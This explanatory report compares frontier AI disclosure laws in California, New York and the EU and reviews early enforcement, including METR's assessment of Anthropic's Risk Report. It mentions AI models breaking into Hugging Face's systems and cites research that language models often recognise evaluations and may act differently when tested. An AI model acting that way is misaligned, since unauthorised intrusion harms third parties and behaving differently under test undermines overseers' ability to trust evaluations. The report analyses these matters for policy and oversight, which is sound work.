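Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new frontier model, send catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents to that office. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it governs its own use of its models.

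New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert. Like California's law, the act requires large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules.

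The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider must publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation for officials. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each of these models, but they publish summaries of these documents only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

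| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Heaviest duties | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations |
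| For the public | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Safety framework | Summary of training data; sometimes summaries of the safety documents |
| For officials | Risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Incidents within 72 hours | Under the code, safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

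The Californian deadlines come from JD Supra and the maximum fine from the legislation tracker BillTrack50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* gives the New York deadline and fines, and notes that individuals can't sue under the law. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, and the EU's maximum is at least 15 times as large.

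Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December.

### The early record

The most useful baseline is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. The 13 companies averaged 40 points out of 100, and xAI and the image generator Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that the average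 fell significantly from the year before, and that xAI and Midjourney shared no information about their models' training data, the models' risks or their steps to reduce those risks.

The fall in the average is hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team changed the indicators and made several stricter, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. The team also scored some companies for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies supplied their own reports and the team prepared the other six. Many of the points concern matters SB 53 doesn't cover, such as environmental impact, so a company could comply fully with the law and still score badly.

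The gap between companies is more informative. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it. If SB 53 works as a minimum standard, the next edition of the Index should show xAI catching up, particularly on risks and safeguards. AI21 Labs and Writer, which are probably too small to face the law's heaviest duties, could serve as a rough comparison group. The test will work only if the Index keeps the relevant indicators unchanged.

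In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. No official finding on the dispute seems to be public.

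In a more serious case, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the incident, which Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called a mistake. The law's definitions probably explain the gap. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a "catastrophic" risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that hurts nobody and does less damage would usually fall outside both definitions.

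California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident in August 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). It isn't clear whether the suit relies on SB 53. If it doesn't, the case resembles the American lawsuits over social media, in which court procedure revealed more than any disclosure law had.

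There seem to be no publicly known fines under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. SB 53 is less than a year old, and the EU has had the power to fine for four months, so the lack of known fines is weak evidence either that companies are complying or that officials are lenient.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

The most detailed test of a developer's safety document so far was voluntary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes Risk Reports under its own safety policy. The second, from August 2026, is 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about it, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that models pursue goals their developer did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which screen for dangerous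 requests, that it had not noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the public and private versions of the section of Anthropic's report on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. This matters because models that help build better models could make dangerous abilities appear before anyone is prepared for them. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

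METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published sentence would also have been true if the factor were 1.3. A year's progress would take about nine months at a factor of 1.3 and about six at 1.97. Platforms are similarly imprecise when they describe their ranking without giving weights.

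The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review may have contributed to this disclosure, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which brings its own disclosure duties.

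METR saw much more than the public did, though still not everything:

| Evidence | METR | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Private version of the August report | Yes | A few quotations |
| Scores of unreleased models | Yes | Partly, in a combined index |
| Analysis of bottlenecks that could slow progress | Yes | Redacted |
| Check of how Anthropic divides its computing power | No; Anthropic dropped it from the agreed scope | No |
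| Trying out the unreleased models | No; METR did not ask to | No |
| METR's full report, about 100 pages | Wrote it | A redacted summary |

Park (2026) reports in *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* ("METR's assessment of AI R&D acceleration inside Anthropic") that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks. They worked on Anthropic's computers and had to request each item, and Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive. Even so, METR found the access better than it had expected.

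According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

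METR's evidence that the public sentence left something out is stronger than its estimate of the true pace of improvement. METR could show the omission just by comparing two versions of a document, but its estimate of the pace depends on assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are. Anthropic's models improved on a composite of benchmark scores by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. Other assumptions about difficulty give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the METR staff involved settled on roughly two, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

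### Safety frameworks and ranking explanations

The studies of users and notices mostly don't apply to safety frameworks, because few people will read one before choosing a chatbot. The route through outside critics applies well. It requires one careful reader, a claim specific enough to be false, and some way to test it. The Midas Project was a careful reader, but the dispute was over whether OpenAI's wording was specific enough. METR's case met all three requirements because Anthropic had published a number and let METR see the data behind it.

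SB 53 lets the Attorney General penalise a large developer for not following its own framework, which makes a false promise risky but also makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Suppose company A promises to delay any model that scores above 60% on a test of hacking skill, while company B promises "appropriate measures" for models with "substantial" risks. If both immediately release a model that scores 65%, only A has clearly broken its promise. Platforms had the same choice between precise and vague wording when they supplied definitions for their DSA audits, and Snapchat's definition of an accessible control was much looser than Pinterest's.

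Officials could reduce this problem by writing the definitions themselves. New York is better placed to do this than the EU was with recommender systems, because New York's Department of Financial Services has rulemaking power that Davis Wright Tremaine describes as broad. The department could require every developer to report results from the same tests and state which result would delay a release. If it lets each company choose its own measures, the frameworks will probably be as hard to compare as the explanations of feeds.

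Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues proposed something similar in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), drawing on the successes and shortcomings of social media companies' transparency reports. They recommend that companies gather the information in one place, in a fixed structure, with context and clear methods, and answer standardised questions set by someone outside the company. Their model was mainly the reports in which platforms count the posts they remove and the government requests they receive, so it offers little evidence on whether companies describe their ranking honestly. But the recommendation that outsiders set the questions closely fits the DSA record. They also wanted reporting to become routine while the industry was young, since social media companies began reporting only after outsiders had documented harm.

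SB 53 handles changes to a document better than Russia's law does. Cyberprotect reserves the right to change its recommendation rules without telling users. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A critic who keeps the old versions can then see when a company loosens a threshold shortly before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one.

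### Filings, incident reports and China's registry

Outsiders can't tell how much China's regulator uses the filings it receives, because it keeps the informative parts secret. California's law may create the same problem. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. Both are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill's official digest, reproduced by CalMatters. The office must publish anonymised summaries of the incidents each year from 2027, but with so few developers, a summary detailed enough to be useful may also reveal which company it describes.

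China's registry at least gives officials a list of who runs which algorithm. A list like that would be less useful for frontier AI, because any official could name most of the leading developers from memory. But officials can't easily learn from outside which unreleased models the developers already use. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts in METR's assessment was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A regulator could ask every developer for that date and a short description of what the model can do. A company could provide both in minutes, and they would be harder to fill with generalities than a 200-character description of an algorithm.

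An incident report covers an event rather than a company's description of its system, so it is closer to the logs that Chinese inspectors require from platforms with trending lists than to a registry entry. But a log records everything, whereas a company files an incident report only if it notices the event and decides that the event meets the legal definition. The Hugging Face break-in shows how much depends on that definition, which the legislature could widen to include unauthorised access to other people's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt.

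The expertise of the office that receives the reports also matters, and even the Chinese and European regulators seem to have lacked some of it. In California, the reports go to an office that mainly prepares for disasters such as fires and earthquakes. That office may well be suited to receive urgent warnings, but it will need specialists to judge a technical summary of how a developer uses its models. China's separate procedure for generative AI avoids part of this problem because officials test the models themselves before launch.

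### Outside assessment and DSA audits

None of the DSA's audits seems to have examined a risk as closely as METR examined the pace of Anthropic's research. Without any legal right to data, METR compared a public statement with the internal figures behind it and disagreed with the company. DSA auditors mostly checked procedures, even though they have a legal right to data. Anthropic didn't pay METR, which removes one of the incentives that critics see in the DSA's system.

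The terms varied a good deal from one assessment to the next:

| METR's assessment | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of the August report, published 20 October | The internal version of the report | Could veto publication or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| Pace of research, with the review of the August report, published 5 November | Private report, internal data, interviews | Could redact non-public information; redacted most of the key evidence |
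| Claude Mythos 5.2, published 9 November | Access to the model and some information from Anthropic | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the result |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work in the first row as relatively lightweight. The conclusions in the third row date from 23 September, and METR (2026) directs readers to the November assessment for a broader view based on much more internal information. A reader who saw only "evaluated by METR" could not tell which of these kinds of scrutiny a document had received. Any law that requires outside assessment would have to specify the assessors' access, the scope of their work and who may edit the result.

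X replaced its auditor after the harshest report of the first round of DSA audits, which suggests that an assessor who criticises a company may not be hired again. METR's experience with Anthropic has so far been different. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic then gave METR far more access for the next report, and in October it announced that six METR employees would work with access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. However, Anthropic is only one company, and it can end the arrangement. It also volunteered for scrutiny, while a law would matter most for companies that would not.

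Redaction is likely to remain a problem even if assessment becomes compulsory. SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, although they must describe what they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. METR's agreement worked in a similar way, because METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions. That is more than BDO's public audit of X offers, since it leaves out even the names of some documents. But a labelled gap doesn't let anyone check the evidence. An official with a right to the full text could, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to obtain METR's full report by subpoena. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.)

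### Where frontier AI differs from feeds

Publication is more promising for safety documents than it was for feeds because the readers are mostly researchers, journalists, officials and business customers. Few people noticed or understood ranking notices, but that matters much less when a few specialists are enough. Mowshowitz and the blogger who posted in August both worked through a 186-page report that few Claude users will ever open. Specialists still need something to check. Experts who read X's code could not reconstruct its ranking in 2025 because the parts that mattered were missing.

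Frontier AI has few developers, which makes oversight easier because a small office could read every framework and question every author. It also makes the effects of disclosure rules harder to measure. The 2025 Index covers 13 companies, so if one of them rose from 14 points to 53, the average would rise by 3 points and look like a modest improvement across the industry. The case for secrecy is also stronger than it is for recommendation algorithms. Publishing how much a like counts in a ranking gives a rival very little, but details of how a laboratory doubled its pace of research might help others do the same. If that pace is the danger, full publication could increase the risk that disclosure was meant to reduce. This is a good reason to restrict some information to officials and assessors, but not to withhold it from them.

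Severe harm is rare, which weakens any system that waits for incidents. If ten developers each had a 2% chance of a reportable incident in a given year, the chance that none of them reported anything would be 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. If the risk were twice as high, a year without reports would still be 66% likely, so an official who saw no reports would learn very little about which risk was real. Researchers could measure the effect of a different feed on thousands of people in seven weeks, but nobody can run such an experiment on catastrophes. Disclosure about frontier AI therefore has to focus on earlier signs, such as near misses, failed safeguards and results close to a threshold. The disclosure of Anthropic's classifier gap was useful, but an incident definition limited to deaths, injuries or huge losses would not have required it.

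The best argument for making disclosure compulsory is that AI developers use unreleased models internally. Outsiders can study a feed with test accounts, but they can't test a model that only its developer's staff can use. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from a single jump, but the internal models rule this out. Mandated disclosure about feeds often repeated what leaks and experiments had already shown, but for unreleased models it could supply facts that outsiders have no other legal way to obtain.

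A ranking formula normally gives the same results whether or not an auditor is watching, unless the company has programmed it to do otherwise, but a language model may respond differently to signs that it is being tested, even if nobody intended this. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though less reliably than people could. A published test result is therefore weaker evidence about a language model than about a recommendation feed. This is an argument against relying on evaluations before release, including China's official ones, and for disclosing records of what models did in ordinary use. Those records can also mislead, but a model in ordinary use has fewer clues that its behaviour will be examined.

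### First step or substitute

SB 53's supporters presented it as a way to learn. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, links the bill to the "trust, but verify" approach of experts Newsom had convened. In its findings, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the legislature accepts that safety will depend on how developers behave as well as on transparency, and that more laws may be needed for models from smaller companies.

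The recommender record gives this view some support. China moved from short filings to checklists and logs, and the Commission's investigation of TikTok inspired a provision in the proposed KIDS Act. In both cases officials seem to have learned more from inspecting companies than from reading the explanations meant for the public. Verification is therefore the more important part of "trust, but verify", and SB 53 has little of it. The law doesn't require an independent audit or give officials a general right to inspect models. How California carries it out could still make a difference, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the state's choices to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

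Critics argue that a disclosure law can take the place of a stronger one. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry. Winshell's December article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects. This second change may harm disclosure more, because insiders such as Frances Haugen revealed more about feeds than any published explanation did, and employees are among the few people who can see how a company uses an unreleased model.

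The Russian off-switch followed the same pattern, since the companies that had opposed it supported the bill once the off-switch was removed. SB 53 fits the pattern less well. Anthropic supported it, but a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three other business groups as opposed unless the bill was amended. These groups would have had little reason to resist if disclosure placed no burden on the industry.

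To show that California's SB 53 displaced a stronger law, critics would need evidence that one would otherwise have passed. That is doubtful, because Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill the legislature passed in 2024, which would have required yearly independent audits and made developers liable for certain severe harms. The realistic alternative to SB 53 may have been no law. Wiener's remark after the Hugging Face break-in also suggests that supporters do not consider the matter settled.

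New York is a better example of displacement because its legislature had already passed a stronger bill before the agreement with Hochul weakened it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%. The original limits were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendments also narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties. Hochul could have vetoed the bill, so even here the stronger version might not have become law. The legislature chose to bring the fines closer to California's, which shows how one state's disclosure law can become the standard that other states settle for.
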